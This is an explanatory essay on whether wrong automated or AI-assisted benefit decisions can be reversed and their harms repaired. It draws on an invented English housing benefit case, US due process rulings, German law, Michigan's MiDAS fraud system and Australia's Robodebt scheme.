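# Assessing whether AI-assisted administrative decisions can be undone before automating them

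## What it takes to undo an administrative decision

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, that affects a person's rights, benefits or legal interests. Examples include refusing a visa, ending a disability payment and demanding that someone repay a debt. Public bodies make very large numbers of these decisions, and for decades they have used software for part of the work, from programs that apply fixed rules to machine-learning models that score people for risk. Some of the decisions are wrong, and although the law offers ways to correct them, a person who wins a correction can still be worse off than if the mistake had never happened. An agency therefore has reason to work out, before automating a type of decision, how much of the harm from a wrong one it could undo. The answer should determine the gate, which is the rule for what software may do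 alone, what must wait and what a person must decide.

### A stopped payment, followed by date

Mrs Tate, an invented claimant, is 68, rents a flat in England from a private landlord and is raising her thirteen-year-old grandson. Housing benefit, a payment towards rent that local councils run, covers her whole rent of £900 a month. (Most people of working age now get help with rent through universal credit instead.) On 4 May the council's computer system matches her record to the wages of a stranger with the same name and date of birth, calculates that her income is over the limit and ends her award overnight, without any official looking at her case.

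On 1 June she misses the rent for the first time. She phones the council without success, and on 15 June she appeals. The government's advice page, *Private renting*, suggests a discretionary housing payment for people who get universal credit or housing benefit, but Mrs Tate no longer gets either. By 1 August she owes three months' rent, £2,700, and on 3 August her landlord gives notice. Under the English rules in force since May 2026, a court must order eviction once the landlord proves three months' arrears, according to the housing charity Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for possession claims*. The landlord must first give four weeks' notice.

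At the hearing on 20 October, Mrs Tate explains that her appeal is pending, but this does not help her. Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions* explains that, under a Court of Appeal direction, courts cannot adjourn an arrears case to await a benefit claim, even when the money is only days away. The new law relaxes this rule for tenants whose universal credit has not arrived, but Mrs Tate is on housing benefit. Bailiffs evict her on 24 November. The council finds her and the boy temporary accommodation in another town, and he starts at a new school on 5 January.

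On 1 March, 37 weeks after Mrs Tate appealed, a tribunal rules that the council was wrong. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the mean age of the social security and child support cases the tribunal finished between April and June 2026 was also 37 weeks. The council pays her £5,400 for the six months of rent it failed to cover.

### Reversal, restoration and what followed

By March the council has reversed its decision about Mrs Tate but only partly restored her position. Reversal is the legal act of cancelling or replacing a decision, whatever happens to its effects. Restoration means putting the person back in the position they would have been in without the wrong decision. This requires both returning the money or service that was withheld and repairing what followed, and one can easily happen without the other. The council has returned what it withheld from Mrs Tate,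 but nobody can give her back her flat because another family now lives there.

A decision can be reversed without any money being paid. A court that quashes a decision generally sends the matter back to the same public body to decide again, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary explain in *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025), and the body may lawfully refuse again. A person can also get the money back but not the other things they lost, as in Mrs Tate's case. In a real case, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Southampton City Council (19 017 103)* (2020), a tenant whose benefit the council had wrongly cancelled stopped his eviction at the last minute by paying the arrears and court costs himself. The council agreed to refund £446 in costs and pay £250 for the upset and trouble, but he kept his home because he found the money in time, not because of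 the remedy. In the ombudsman's *London Borough of Lewisham (24 005 577)*, by contrast, the council restored a woman to the position she would have been in had it properly told her that her benefit had stopped.

The £250 in Southampton is compensation, meaning money or another substitute for a loss that cannot be restored. Harm is irreparable when neither restoration nor compensation makes the loss good. How much of Mrs Tate's loss is irreparable is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence concerns the child. Courts in Chicago and New York assign eviction cases to judges at random. *The Effects of Eviction on Children* (Collinson, Dutz and colleagues, 2025) compares children whose families drew a strict judge with children whose families drew a lenient one, which isolates the effect of eviction from that of the poverty that usually comes before it. Eviction caused more absences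 and school changes. It also cut the chance of finishing high school by 12.5 percentage points, against a graduation rate of 68% among children whose families went to court and kept their homes, according to *The Impact of Evictions on Children*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

These figures are American and may not apply to an English town, but the mechanism matters more here than the exact size. Eviction Lab (2025), a US research group, found that pupils who moved after an eviction went to schools with lower test scores than pupils who moved for other reasons, though the gaps were often small. Collinson and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to disruption at home and in schooling rather than to worse schools. If they are right, sending the grandson back to his old school in March would repair little of the harm, which lies in the months he has already lost.

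It can also be hard to prove what harm a wrong decision caused. *New benefits and taxation decisions*, a bulletin of complaint rulings, describes a council that took from October 2016 to March 2020 to assess a housing benefit claim correctly. The claimant lost her home in 2017. The investigator found the council at fault for the delay but would not attribute the eviction to it, because the missing benefit would not have cleared all her arrears. Many claimants are already behind with the rent when a wrong decision is made, and they may never be able to prove what harm it did.

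### The conditions for restoration

Restoration depends on five conditions, and a failure in any one of them can defeat it.

Somebody has to notice the error. Mrs Tate notices on 1 June, but she cannot correct anything. Detection time is the time between a wrong decision taking effect and someone with power to correct it learning of it, so hers runs from 4 May until a council officer or a judge reads her appeal and understands it. The error in her case was at least visible, because a payment stopped. A person whose award was too low from the first day has no missing payment to alert her. People also cannot easily examine the software behind a decision. *What we do*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, reports that people cannot scrutinise or challenge decisions affecting their rights because the means of finding out about public bodies' use of AI are inadequate.

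A route of challenge has to exist in practice as well as in law. Some councils have delayed housing benefit appeals or failed to process them, as Watts reported in *Vulnerable people refused fair hearing in way some councils deal with appeals*.

Whoever hears the challenge needs the power and the budget to act on it. A clerk who can see that the wages on Mrs Tate's file are a stranger's cannot help her if the system will not let the clerk remove them. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a study of software in American benefit programmes, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that staff who oversee such systems need time and support to overturn their outputs, and that agencies must design jobs accordingly.

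The agency needs a record of how things stood before the decision. To pay the £5,400, the council has to know what Mrs Tate's award was and why she qualified. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe American benefit systems that lacked audit trails, so people challenging a decision could not reconstruct the reasons for it.

Finally, the correction has to arrive before the decision has further effects. If the council had reinstated the award in July, it could have undone nearly everything with a single payment. But Mrs Tate loses her home 23 weeks after she appeals, and the average appeal takes 37 weeks. An agency can roughly estimate both times before it automates any decision whose usual consequences it knows. Under a rule of payment pending appeal, a benefit continues until someone has decided the challenge to its termination, so the person does not lose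 that income while waiting. The agency then also pays people who turn out not to be entitled, and may not get the money back. Courts in some countries have had to decide when the law requires a hearing before the payment stops.

### What the ordinary remedies can order

Most legal systems offer some version of the English remedies. The usual first step is internal review, in which the public body reconsiders its own decision. It can replace the decision and pay what it owes without anyone going to court. According to the *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) from the Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, internal reviews settle far more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do. However, the reviewer works for the body that made the mistake and often relies on the same record. If that record wrongly includes someone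 else's wages, the reviewer may well reach the same answer.

An independent tribunal hears the facts afresh and can replace the council's decision with its own, which entitles the claimant to the missing benefit. It cannot order anyone to compensate a claimant who was evicted because the benefit was missing. In April to June 2026, tribunals changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the social security and child support cases they cleared at a hearing. This suggests that internal review leaves many errors uncorrected, although 60% is not the error rate of the whole benefit system, because people who expect to lose mostly do not appeal.

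Judicial review is a claim in the High Court that a public body acted unlawfully. The court does not usually consider whether the decision was the best one. It can quash the decision, which the law then treats as never having had any effect. It can also order the body to act, forbid something the body plans to do, or declare what the law is, although nobody can enforce a declaration. It cannot write the new decision itself, with narrow exceptions for the rulings of courts and tribunals. It can grant interim relief, a temporary order while the case is pending, which may be the only remedy fast enough to help someone in Mrs Tate's position.

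Even a successful claimant has no right to these remedies, because they are at the court's discretion. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in claims begun since July 2022 a judge may also delay the quashing or limit its retrospective effect, and must consider "any detriment to good administration" when deciding whether to do so. A public body facing thousands of wrong decisions from one computer fault would have an obvious argument that undoing them all would cause such detriment.

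An ombudsman investigates complaints about poor administration without the technicalities of a court claim. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guidance on remedies* (2025) aims to put people back in the position they would have been in had nothing gone wrong. But payments are often modest and largely symbolic, the ombudsman does not assess economic losses, and nobody can force a council to comply. Councils nearly always comply eventually. Leicester City Council at first refused to pay a combined £5,275 to families it had kept in bed and breakfast accommodation for longer than the law allows, and agreed only after two public reports, according to the ombudsman's *Families due to receive long-overdue remedies after Leicester City Council reverses refusal* (2026). Delay is more common than refusal and affects more than one in five remedies, according to Local Government Lawyer's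 *More than one in five remedies recommended by Ombudsman being implemented*.

Damages are the hardest remedy to get, though most people would expect them after losing a home through an official mistake. English law gives no general right to money when a public body acts unlawfully, so the claimant needs a recognised legal basis, such as false imprisonment, a breach of the Human Rights Act or the recovery of money paid under an unlawful demand. Someone who paid a debt that the state had no right to demand can therefore sue to get the money back, but someone evicted because the state wrongly stopped their benefit must find another ground to claim for the eviction.

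### Why software changes the problem

In an AI-assisted decision, software scores, recommends or drafts, and an official formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without an official considering the individual case. Official vocabulary blurs this distinction. The New Zealand Law Commission, announcing a review in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), uses "automated decision-making" for technology that assists a decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated even if software only gives an officer a score or a summary. The decision about Mrs Tate was automated, although the program only matched names and dates and used no machine learning. If an officer had seen the match and approved it, the decision would have been AI-assisted, with one more chance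 to catch the mistake before 4 May. It is uncertain how good that chance would have been, because Calo and Citron point to a strong tendency to defer to a computer's findings, and an officer with two hundred matches to clear in a day has little opportunity to check each one.

The larger change is that errors become correlated, because a fault in a rule or a model affects every case that meets the same condition. Human officials also make many mistakes, but a clerk who misreads one file harms one household, and another clerk will probably make a different mistake. In Colorado, according to Calo and Citron, a benefits system running on more than 900 coded rules ended public health cover for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. The people who wrote and approved the rules were at fault, and the software applied their error consistently.

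Predictive models can fail at similar scale. In Britain, a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) algorithm flagged high-risk housing benefit claims for review. Big Brother Watch (2024), a British privacy campaign group, reports in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* that two out of three claims flagged in the pilot were for the wrong amount. But once the algorithm was in use, two thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, and more than 200,000 flags were wrong, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 738*. A flag led to a review but did not by itself stop anyone's payments, so officials also played a part in any termination that followed.

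One London case may show the whole sequence. Wandsworth council ended a mother's housing benefit in 2021 after asking for documents it did not need, and she built up more than £20,000 in arrears. The council conceded and paid her over £19,000 only after her lawyers served draft grounds for judicial review, as Smulian reported in *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination*. Her barrister suspected that the DWP algorithm had prompted the check, but nobody has proved this, and the council called the affair an administrative error.

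The remedies mostly work one person at a time. When Mrs Tate wins, the tribunal replaces the decision about her but leaves in place those about other people whom the program matched to strangers. Each of them has to notice the error, appeal and wait in the same queue. In April to June 2026, the tribunal received 46,000 social security and child support cases, finished 31,000 and had about 129,000 open at the end. If a fault wrongly stopped 10,000 payments and everyone affected appealed, their cases would equal nearly a third of what the tribunal finishes in a quarter, so the wait would grow just when more people needed a quick decision. The Law Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions and notes that no specific legal framework governs them.

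When errors are correlated, a repeated fault can be corrected for everyone at once, which is an advantage. The ombudsman can already look into injustice to people who have not complained, and an agency that finds its own fault can do the same without waiting for anybody, but it needs a way to find the people affected. Mrs Tate's council would need a log of every match the program had made since it went live, with each person's award as it stood the day before the match.

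## When the law requires a hearing before the harm

An agency that gives claimants a hearing before it stops their payments has far fewer people to find and repay afterwards. American courts have argued since 1970 about when the Constitution requires a hearing first, and much of the argument is about how well later payment can repair the harm.

The Due Process Clauses of the US Constitution bar government from taking a person's property without due process of law. Courts treat a benefit as property if a statute entitles the claimant to it, so the claimant must get a hearing at some point. The difficult question is whether the hearing must come before the payment stops.

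### Welfare recipients and the means to live

In the late 1960s, New York City residents on two welfare programmes sued because officials had ended their aid, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. Caseworkers made these decisions without software. After the lawsuits began, the city required caseworkers with doubts about a recipient's eligibility to discuss them with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before aid could end. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official confirmed the decision, the aid stopped at once. The recipient could still have a full hearing afterwards before an independent state officer, and anyone who won received all the money the city had withheld.

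New York therefore offered both reversal and repayment. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Welfare paid for food, clothing, housing and medical care, and stopping it during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone who has to concentrate on finding the next meal is less able to fight the welfare office. In any appeal system, a wrong decision can weaken a person's ability to get it corrected.

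The city had a serious argument about cost. Most people don't challenge a termination, so holding hearings only after benefits stop avoids many of them. Money paid to ineligible people during a dispute is also probably lost, since they have little to repay it with. The Court accepted that prior hearings would cost more, but thought the claimants' need clearly outweighed the expense, which the state could reduce by holding hearings promptly.

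The Court required a hearing, but not a full trial. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to speak in person and question adverse witnesses. The recipient may bring a lawyer, but the state need not provide one. An impartial official must decide based on the evidence and give reasons. The Court rejected a purely written procedure because most recipients could not write effectively, and because it did not trust the caseworker who had collected the evidence against a recipient to present the recipient's side. At such a hearing, Mrs Tate could have explained in about five minutes that the wages on her file belonged to somebody else.

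### Disability payments and the three factors

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited *Goldberg* in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and set out the test that American courts still apply. Eldridge had received disability insurance benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that it already had enough evidence and that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. In July the Social Security Administration told him that his payments would stop after that month.

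Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing. Instead he went to court and argued, relying on *Goldberg*, that the hearing had to take place before his benefits ended. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two.

Under the *Mathews* test, a court weighs three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
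3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would take.

On the first factor, the majority reasoned that a claimant who eventually won would receive full back pay, so his "sole interest" was in having the income without interruption. The majority considered that interest weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability insurance depends on work record and health, and a disabled worker may also have savings, a spouse's wages or a private pension. If the family fell below subsistence level, other public assistance would become available.

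On the second factor, the majority thought that a hearing would add little. Disability decisions depend mostly on written medical reports, whereas a welfare decision may depend on whether an official believes the claimant. Eldridge had also been able to see the evidence and answer it in writing before his payments stopped. On the third factor, the government would have to hold more hearings and pay more ineligible people while they waited, because almost everyone would appeal if payments continued in the meantime. The majority added that this cost might eventually reduce the money available for deserving claimants, since welfare budgets are limited.

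### What back pay could not return

The majority knew that a decision took 10 to 11 months from the request for a hearing. Claimants had to go through reconsideration before requesting one, so more than a year passed between the last payment and the decision. The majority conceded that the hardship could be significant, and that a person too disabled to work had little chance of finding even a temporary job.

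Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justice Marshall, wrote that in the meantime a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, creditors had repossessed their furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Brennan took this account from the oral argument, and the Court never decided whether Eldridge was still disabled. But if he was, back pay would have reached the family about a year after they needed it to keep their house. Brennan also thought that a worker's ability to apply for another benefit did not excuse wrongly denying him the first.

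These facts did not change the result partly because the majority designed the rule for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That approach is defensible for a constitutional rule about a programme with some 3.7 million recipients, but it is a poor way to find out whether harm can be undone. Irreparable losses fall mainly on the exceptions, households with no savings and a lender or landlord about to act, and an agency that considers only its average claimant will tend to miss these households.

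Before reaching the merits, the Court also had to decide whether Eldridge could sue without first using the ordinary appeals. It let him do so, partly because he had at least a plausible claim that retroactive payments could not make good the harm of a wrong termination. The Court said that any claim to a prior hearing rests on the idea that a later hearing cannot give full relief. Treating reversibility as the central issue at this stage is in tension with the Court's decision on the merits, where it largely assumed that back pay would suffice.

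The evidence on errors was inconclusive. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all cases to 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, and the estimated cost of continuing payments depends heavily on which rate is used. Continuing payments to 1,000 people would have meant paying about 414 ineligible people at the higher rate and 967 at the lower one. Neither estimate is reliable because, as with the English tribunal figures, the people who appeal are not typical, and those who gave up were not necessarily ineligible. The Court gave the figures little weight, noting that claimants could add new evidence at every stage and that 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination.

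### The limits of a later court order

A claimant with no right to a prior hearing can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, an interim order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a case about the Navy's use of sonar, sets out the usual test. The judge considers whether the claimant is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, which side would suffer more, and where the public interest lies. Lower courts had sometimes accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm, but the Court called that standard too lenient.

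Lost income usually fails the test for irreparable injury. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a probationary government employee tried to block her dismissal while she appealed. According to LexPlug's summary, *Sampson, Administrator, General Services Administration, et al. v. Murray*, the rule from the case is that a temporary loss of income is not enough to show irreparable injury, especially where a statute provides for back pay. This reasoning is close to that in *Mathews* and has the same weakness when the claimant has nothing else to live on.

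Courts have been readier to step in when the loss is medical care, which nobody can provide retrospectively. In the First Circuit's *Massachusetts Ass'n of Older Americans v. Alexander Sharp, II, Etc* (1983), people had lost Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, because they no longer qualified for a separate welfare programme. The trial judge had refused an injunction because they could avoid most of the harm by applying again. The appeal court held that they should keep their cover until the state had reassessed them. In *Blum v. Caldwell* (1980), New York asked the U.S. Supreme Court to suspend, during its appeal, an injunction protecting elderly, blind and disabled Medicaid claimants, but was refused.

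A loss of money can also become irreparable because of how other people react to it. In *Rene Sockwell, a Minor v. Francis Maloney*, an appeal court upheld an injunction protecting payments for foster children. The children depended on the money for their daily needs, and their foster parents might have stopped caring for them if the payments were reduced or ended. Mrs Tate's landlord is in the position of those foster parents, because his response to someone else's wrong decision did the lasting damage.

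When a state runs a benefits program, a federal court may not be able to order it to pay missed benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974) arose because Illinois took almost four months to act on John Jordan's application for disability aid, when federal rules allowed 45 days. A trial judge ordered the state to meet the deadlines in future and to pay what it had wrongly withheld from eligible people who had applied between July 1968 and April 1971. The Supreme Court kept the order on deadlines but struck down the order to pay withheld benefits, by five votes to four. It read the Eleventh Amendment as barring private lawsuits in federal court that would take money from a state's treasury without the state's consent.

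Justice Douglas objected that an order about the future and an order about the past have the same effect on the treasury. The majority answered that a state with a fixed welfare budget would have to pay for its old mistakes with money meant for current claimants. It also quoted a lower court judge, who said that retroactive payments become "compensatory rather than remedial" as time goes by. A claimant who is paid years late can no longer use the money for the food or rent it was meant to cover, so the payment compensates for the harm but doesn't undo it.

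*Edelman* is consistent with the reasoning in *Mathews*, because Eldridge's benefit was federal and a federal statute promised him back pay. But it means an agency cannot assume a court will be able to order repayment. State law may provide for it, as New York's did, and the Eleventh Amendment does not protect counties in the same way. When Jordan's case returned as *Quern v. Jordan* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a federal judge to make Illinois write to the people affected, but only to tell them that they could ask the state to consider their claims. An earlier draft had gone too far by telling each person how much the state owed them. People at least learned that something might have gone wrong, but Illinois decided whether to pay them.

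### Rules that keep the decision from taking effect

Legislatures can require more than the Constitution does. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Mathews* that federal regulations in force by 1975 required states to offer hearings before ending welfare in the main federally supported programmes. States did not always comply. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Case Notes* list two rulings in which courts found that state welfare rules broke the federal requirements on paying people whose hearings were pending.

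Congress later gave people in Eldridge's position much of what he had asked for. Section 223(g) of the Social Security Act lets people whose disability benefits are about to end on medical grounds choose to keep them until an administrative law judge has decided their case. Congress enacted it as a temporary measure in 1983 and later made it permanent. The regulations normally require people to ask within ten days of receiving the notice. Those who lose may have to repay the money, although the agency can waive the debt if they appealed in good faith.

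Medicaid regulations are similar. If a patient asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect, the state must generally continue the service until the decision, and it may recover the cost if the state wins. Food assistance under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) can also continue, but only to the end of the period the state had already approved. In all these programmes, claimants must request a hearing promptly to get this protection. The risk of a debt may also deter cautious claimants, including some who would have won.

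German law is more protective by default. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or a court action against a burdensome decision has suspensive effect, so the authority may not enforce the decision while the challenge is pending. The person does not have to prove irreparable harm or persuade a judge first. But the exceptions are wide. Taxes and other public charges remain payable, urgent police orders take effect at once, and other statutes can remove the suspension. An authority can also order immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why the public interest, or another party's overriding interest, requires it. The person can then ask a court to restore the suspension.

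The social courts have a similar rule with its own exceptions, one of which covers much the same group as *Goldberg*. Under section 39 of Book II of the Social Code, an objection does not suspend a decision that withdraws or reduces basic income support for jobseekers. A claimant who cannot manage without the money must therefore seek an interim order from a court. An objection to a demand for repayment of past benefits generally does suspend collection. Suspension does not help a new applicant whom the authority has refused, because there is no existing payment to preserve.

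Payment pending appeal in the United States and suspensive effect in Germany protect people only if they learn of a decision in time to object. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people faced a system under which people often did not learn of decisions in time.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system. At about the same time, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that it charged more than 40,000 people with fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The fraud findings were fully automated. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) call MiDAS "AI-driven" in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, but a federal appeal court described its method as logic trees,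 and its known faults are those of fixed rules and bad data.

One of the rules spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.) Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other nine. The average is $400 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $400 in each of those nine weeks. The system also lacked some records because the agency had converted data from its old system inaccurately and left out information from recent paper documents.

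A mismatch like this would have done little harm if someone had asked the worker about it. MiDAS did put a questionnaire in the person's online account and allow ten days for a reply. But it searched up to six years back, and people who had long since stopped claiming had no reason to check their accounts. According to the allegations the federal appeal court summarised in 2019, the agency did not email, write or phone to alert them. If a person did not reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system automatically found fraud, without distinguishing lies from honest mistakes.

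The right to benefits then ended immediately and the penalties began. The agency demanded money by letter without explaining the factual basis, and it often sent the letters to the wrong address or never sent them. People had thirty days to appeal, but most found out after the deadline. Anyone who rang the helpline had less than a one in ten chance of an answer.

The penalty was up to 400% of the alleged overpayment. If the worker in the example had received $300 a week for those nine weeks, the agency could have demanded the $2,700 back, plus a $10,800 penalty and interest. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and a few faced more than $187,000. To collect, the state garnished wages and seized state and federal tax refunds. Its annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million.

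Michigan could return a tax refund later, but people had lost other things by then. Gilman describes foreclosures, homelessness, attempted suicides and broken marriages, and people who could not find work because a fraud finding appeared in background checks. Gilman gives the number of bankruptcies as more than a thousand in one passage and over 11,000 in another. Nobody has established how many of these people would have gone bankrupt anyway.

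The best-known measure of the system's accuracy comes from a review of about 22,000 of the 40,000 fraud findings, 93% of which turned out not to involve fraud. Gilman credits the review to the agency itself, whereas the federal appeal court credited the state's Auditor General. The 93% rate may not apply to the findings that weren't reviewed, but even if all of those were correct, roughly half of the 40,000 were wrong.

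Officials had reason to suspect this long before the review. Administrative law judges were throwing cases out, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". By 2014, enough judges had ruled this way to show that something was badly wrong. The agency's managers complained about the judges, and the automated findings continued until 2015. Each ruling corrected only one person's case, so detection time for the overall fault depended less on when a judge first noticed it than on when someone with power over the software was willing to act.

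The software made the errors quickly and in bulk. Michigan's penalties made each error far more expensive than the benefit in dispute, and officials had chosen to treat people who did not respond as guilty after removing most of the staff who could have caught mistakes. In 2017 the legislature required human involvement in fraud findings, and the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

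### Bauserman and the price of late repair

Those refunds left open whether the state owed people anything more. The lead plaintiff in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action, had lost a tax refund and part of his wages because of a false accusation. He sued in Michigan's courts under the state constitution, which avoided the obstacle in *Edelman*.

The courts first had to decide whether the claims were on time. A claim against the state required notice within six months of the event behind it, and in 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals counted from the agency's fraud notices and dismissed the case. Two years later the Michigan Supreme Court held that the period began when the state took the money, which saved the claims of people whose property it had seized less than six months before notice was given. In 2022 the same court decided that people could seek damages from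 the state for a breach of the constitution's due process clause. A $20 million settlement followed and became final in 2024. The lawsuit began in September 2015, so Gilman's statement that the litigation took more than ten years is true only if one counts from the launch of MiDAS in 2013.

The federal case went worse for claimants. They sued officials and the companies that had built the system, and their due process claims survived the first motion to dismiss. The court then refused to treat the claimants as a class because their losses differed too much, which left four people. In 2023 it held that the officials were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Unlike the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, the four had not lost a continuing benefit. They had received notices of some kind, and the state took their money months or years later. Two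 of the companies settled, for $120,000 and $60,000.

*Goldberg* leaves a gap in the constitutional rule because it protects people whose payment is about to stop, and many of those MiDAS accused had no current payment and lost money through debt collection. The delay before collection could have given them time for a hearing, but it was useful only to those who knew about the accusation and understood it. A separate lawsuit, *Saunders*, concerned people who had to repay alleged debts before their appeals were over, which is the harm that suspensive effect is meant to prevent. The parties agreed to a $55 million settlement, which was still awaiting final approval in April 2025.

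### Measuring error before deciding

Cases like these examine a system after it has hurt people, and often concentrate on the wording of notices. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that due process should also require agencies to measure how well a system works before they rely on it. The second *Mathews* factor is the risk of a wrongful deprivation, which a court cannot weigh if nobody knows the error rate. On this argument, an agency that adopts AI for benefit decisions without evaluating it probably violates the Constitution. The evaluation has to measure how well staff and software perform together, and compare that with what staff achieved before.

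Their main evidence that agencies can do this comes from the US tax authority's telephone helpline. In 1978 Congress asked government auditors to test it. In the first audit, which used a small sample, staff answered about 96% of calls and gave the right answer 87% of the time. After years of disagreement about methods, the tax authority built its own system of test calls in 1988, and the auditors found it reliable the following year. The system still runs, and measured accuracy on tax law questions at 90.4% in 2023.

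As part of that programme, the tax authority tried software in 1989 that guided staff through the questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The auditors then found that nobody had checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, a problem that testing the software alone would have missed. The White House budget office refused further funding until there had been more testing.

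Few benefit agencies have comparable figures. Wisconsin used a tool to help clear holds on unemployment claims, with reported error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%. The federal error measure for ordinary unemployment decisions is 29% to 33%, but it also counts procedural faults such as poor explanations, so comparing the figures doesn't show whether the tool helped. Nevada is developing software that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and recommends a decision, which reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials promise that a person will review every recommendation. A former deputy director at the US labour department worried that a reviewer facing a backlog would approve recommendations without properly checking them. The agency would have to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations to know whether this happens.

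A rule that demands evidence only from new technology would favour human decision-making, which often goes unmeasured too and can work badly. In 2023, nearly half of the refusals of food assistance were improper or lacked adequate notice. In Missouri, staff shortages made it practically impossible for some people to book the interview that the food assistance agency required, and the agency then refused them for not having had one. To address this, Ho and colleagues would let agencies run small pilots with safeguards and collect figures on human decisions at the same time. They also want continuous checks, because a system that does well in a test may do badly with real claimants.

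Heavy testing requirements could also discourage harmless uses. Martin and colleagues object to rules that attach the same safeguards to every use of AI in benefits, whether the software decides claims or only turns scanned forms into text. They want scrutiny to increase with the software's autonomy, and suggest that staff regularly check a random sample of its outputs. This is sensible, but autonomy is only part of the risk. Software that corrects postcodes may be fully autonomous, yet its corrections are easy to undo. A recommendation to end someone's home care can do lasting harm if a busy official accepts it.

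The legal case is less settled than the practical one. Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly imposes a binding duty to evaluate, and that courts are reluctant to impose one. They say that the Michigan courts found untested automated decision-making unconstitutional in *Bauserman*, but the 2022 ruling they cite decided that the claimants could seek damages, not that they had proved their case. A Missouri case may be a better precedent, because a federal judge there ordered the agency to measure and report its call waiting times and the share of refusals caused by missed interviews.

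To carry out whatever evaluation the law requires, an agency also needs people who understand the system. Calo and Citron argue that efforts to restore due process overlook the expertise agencies lose when they automate. Before a federal court blocked Arkansas's home care algorithm, state officials admitted that they had failed to detect errors the claimants found, and that they often lacked the expertise to detect them.

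A simple test, however, would have been enough to find a fault as large as Michigan's. Before sending any accusations, the agency could have picked twenty findings at random and checked them with the claimants and their employers. If half of all findings were wrong, the chance that all twenty would prove correct was about one in a million. Rarer faults are harder to find. If 1% of findings are wrong, an agency has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error, and a 1% error rate among 40,000 people means 400 false accusations. An agency can test for common errors in advance, but to protect people from rare ones it has to give them a real chance to answer before it takes their money.

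## How Australia refunded the Robodebt debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme gave people a chance to respond before the government took their money, but anyone who could not respond well enough was given a debt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received social security payments. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's summary of its ruling approving a first settlement.

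The government has since cancelled the debts, returned the money and agreed to a second settlement. A wrongful decision to collect a debt should be one of the easiest to undo, because the agency knows whom it took money from and how much, and a national government can afford to repay it. If repayment can put people back where they were, it should have done so here.

### From a tax record to a debt

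Centrelink, the agency that pays most Australian benefits, had the earnings that people had reported each fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office had separate figures for their wages, usually as totals for much longer periods. The software used a method called income averaging, which divided the tax office total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review and treated the result as the person's income in each one. Where the averaged figure was higher than the income the person had reported, the software identified a possible overpayment.

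The agency then sent the person a notice asking them to explain the difference. If they did not supply enough information, it issued them a debt. A creditor normally has to show that money is owed, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the agency's figure, sometimes with payslips from a job that had ended years earlier. The government collected the debts by making deductions from later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts (Beach 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). It also used private debt collectors. It twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led the class action, for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

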